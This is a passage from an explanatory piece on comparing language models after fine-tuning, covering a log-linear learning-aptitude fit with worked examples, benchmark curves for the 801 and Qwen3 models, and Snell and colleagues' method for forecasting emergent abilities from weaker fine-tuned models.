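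It is harder to say why the two sets of scores disagree, because they come from different benchmarks. The scores before fine-tuning are averages over 22 tests, and those after it are averages over 13 tests intended for fine-tuned models. Perhaps fine-tuning revealed progress that the pre-trained model couldn't show, or perhaps the second set of tests was better at detecting progress. Running both sets of tests before and after fine-tuning would help separate these explanations. Cai and colleagues are also assessing their own model, and they chose the fine-tuning data, so they have an interest in a measure that shows the model still improving.

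### Learning aptitude

Cai and colleagues also compare how quickly different models improve during fine-tuning. They fit a straight line to each model's score against the logarithm of the amount of training:

s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

N is the amount of fine-tuning, measured in training steps, and N₀ is the amount at the first measurement. The fitted score at N₀ is b. Here k is the slope, the number of points gained each time training grows tenfold, rather than the number of examples. The paper defines a model's learning aptitude as how efficiently it learns from more data, and uses b and k together to judge it.

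Suppose one model has b = 40 and k = 5, and another has b = 30 and k = 15. The second starts 10 points behind but gains 10 points more from each tenfold increase, so the lines cross at N = 10N₀, where both models score 45. The amount of training each one needs depends on the target:

| Target score | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2.5 N₀ | 6.3 N₀ |
| 45 | 10 N₀ | 10 N₀ |
| 50 | 100 N₀ | 21.5 N₀ |

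The second model needs about 2.5 times more data than the first to reach 42, but about 4.6 times less to reach 50, so neither model is more efficient in general.

The curves crossed in a real comparison too. On BFCL, a test of how well models use software tools, the 801 model scored 31.3 at the first measurement and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. Their slopes were 8.62 and 3.33 respectively. The 801 model was ahead at every shared measurement from step 697 onwards and finished with 48.7 against 46.3. Straight lines with these slopes, starting from the first scores, would not have crossed until about step 2,400, so the formula describes these curves only roughly.

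It fits even less well on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve real programming problems. Qwen3 scored zero at its first three measurements and reached only 8.8 by step 1,922, at which point the 801 model scored 43.4. A line fitted through a flat stretch at zero and a later rise describes neither part well.

The slope called "learning aptitude" may reflect what a model has already been trained on as well as a general ability to learn. The 801 model's pre-training included more than 100 billion tokens of recorded work by AI agents on software tasks, which could explain both its higher starting score on SWE-bench Pro and its faster progress. Comparing the slopes on a task new to both models, as suggested earlier for model A, would help to separate the effect of earlier training from general learning ability.

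Each fit also uses checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run, so it describes a training-time curve, not a learning curve.

### Forecasting from weaker models

If fine-tuning shows what a model could soon do, it may also help predict what a stronger model will do without fine-tuning. On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain level of pre-training, and then begin to improve, which people call emergence. It is hard to forecast because weaker models' scores don't show when the improvement will start.

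Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to improve at an earlier stage of pre-training than models given only a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the improvement began. They describe the score with this formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, which falls as models get stronger. The score stays at B until L drops below E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. E is therefore the loss at which the ability emerges. It depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

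E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants, and k is unrelated to the slope in the previous formula. The researchers estimate the constants from weak models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. Using only checkpoints of the version with 3 billion parameters, they forecast when the versions with 7 and 13 billion would begin to improve on four benchmarks. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the correct loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They then left out the strongest of the small checkpoints to see how early the forecasts could have succeeded:

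| Benchmark | Computation needed for emergence, relative to the strongest model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The larger models already existed, so these were not forecasts of unknown results. Snell and colleagues also compared several versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks, which may make their preferred version look more accurate than it would be on a new task. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though another, made from weaker models, succeeded.

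They could not check their forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Without fine-tuning, the LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that a model trained in the same way would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues independently found that fine-tuning makes abilities emerge earlier. Among their older models, MMLU scores began to improve at about 10²² pre-training operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly 17 times fewer. This supports the pattern behind the forecasts but doesn't test the forecasts. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out latent abilities or speeds up the learning of new ones. The forecasts could work in either case,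 so their success is not evidence that the weaker models already had the skill.

### Choosing a comparison

Someone who plans to use a model unchanged needs to know how it performs now, and should compare models without extra training. The scores should reflect any difficulty with the answer format, because users will face it too. Someone who plans to adapt a model needs to know what it could soon do, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential, so each model should get the same extra training before the test.

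Models should be compared after the amount of training the user can do, because their ranking may change with the number of examples. A ranking after 50,000 examples could mislead a developer who has only 100, or a safety researcher who wants to know which model someone could most easily make dangerous with 100. The researcher has to compare the models at 100 examples, and preferably at several smaller and larger numbers as well.
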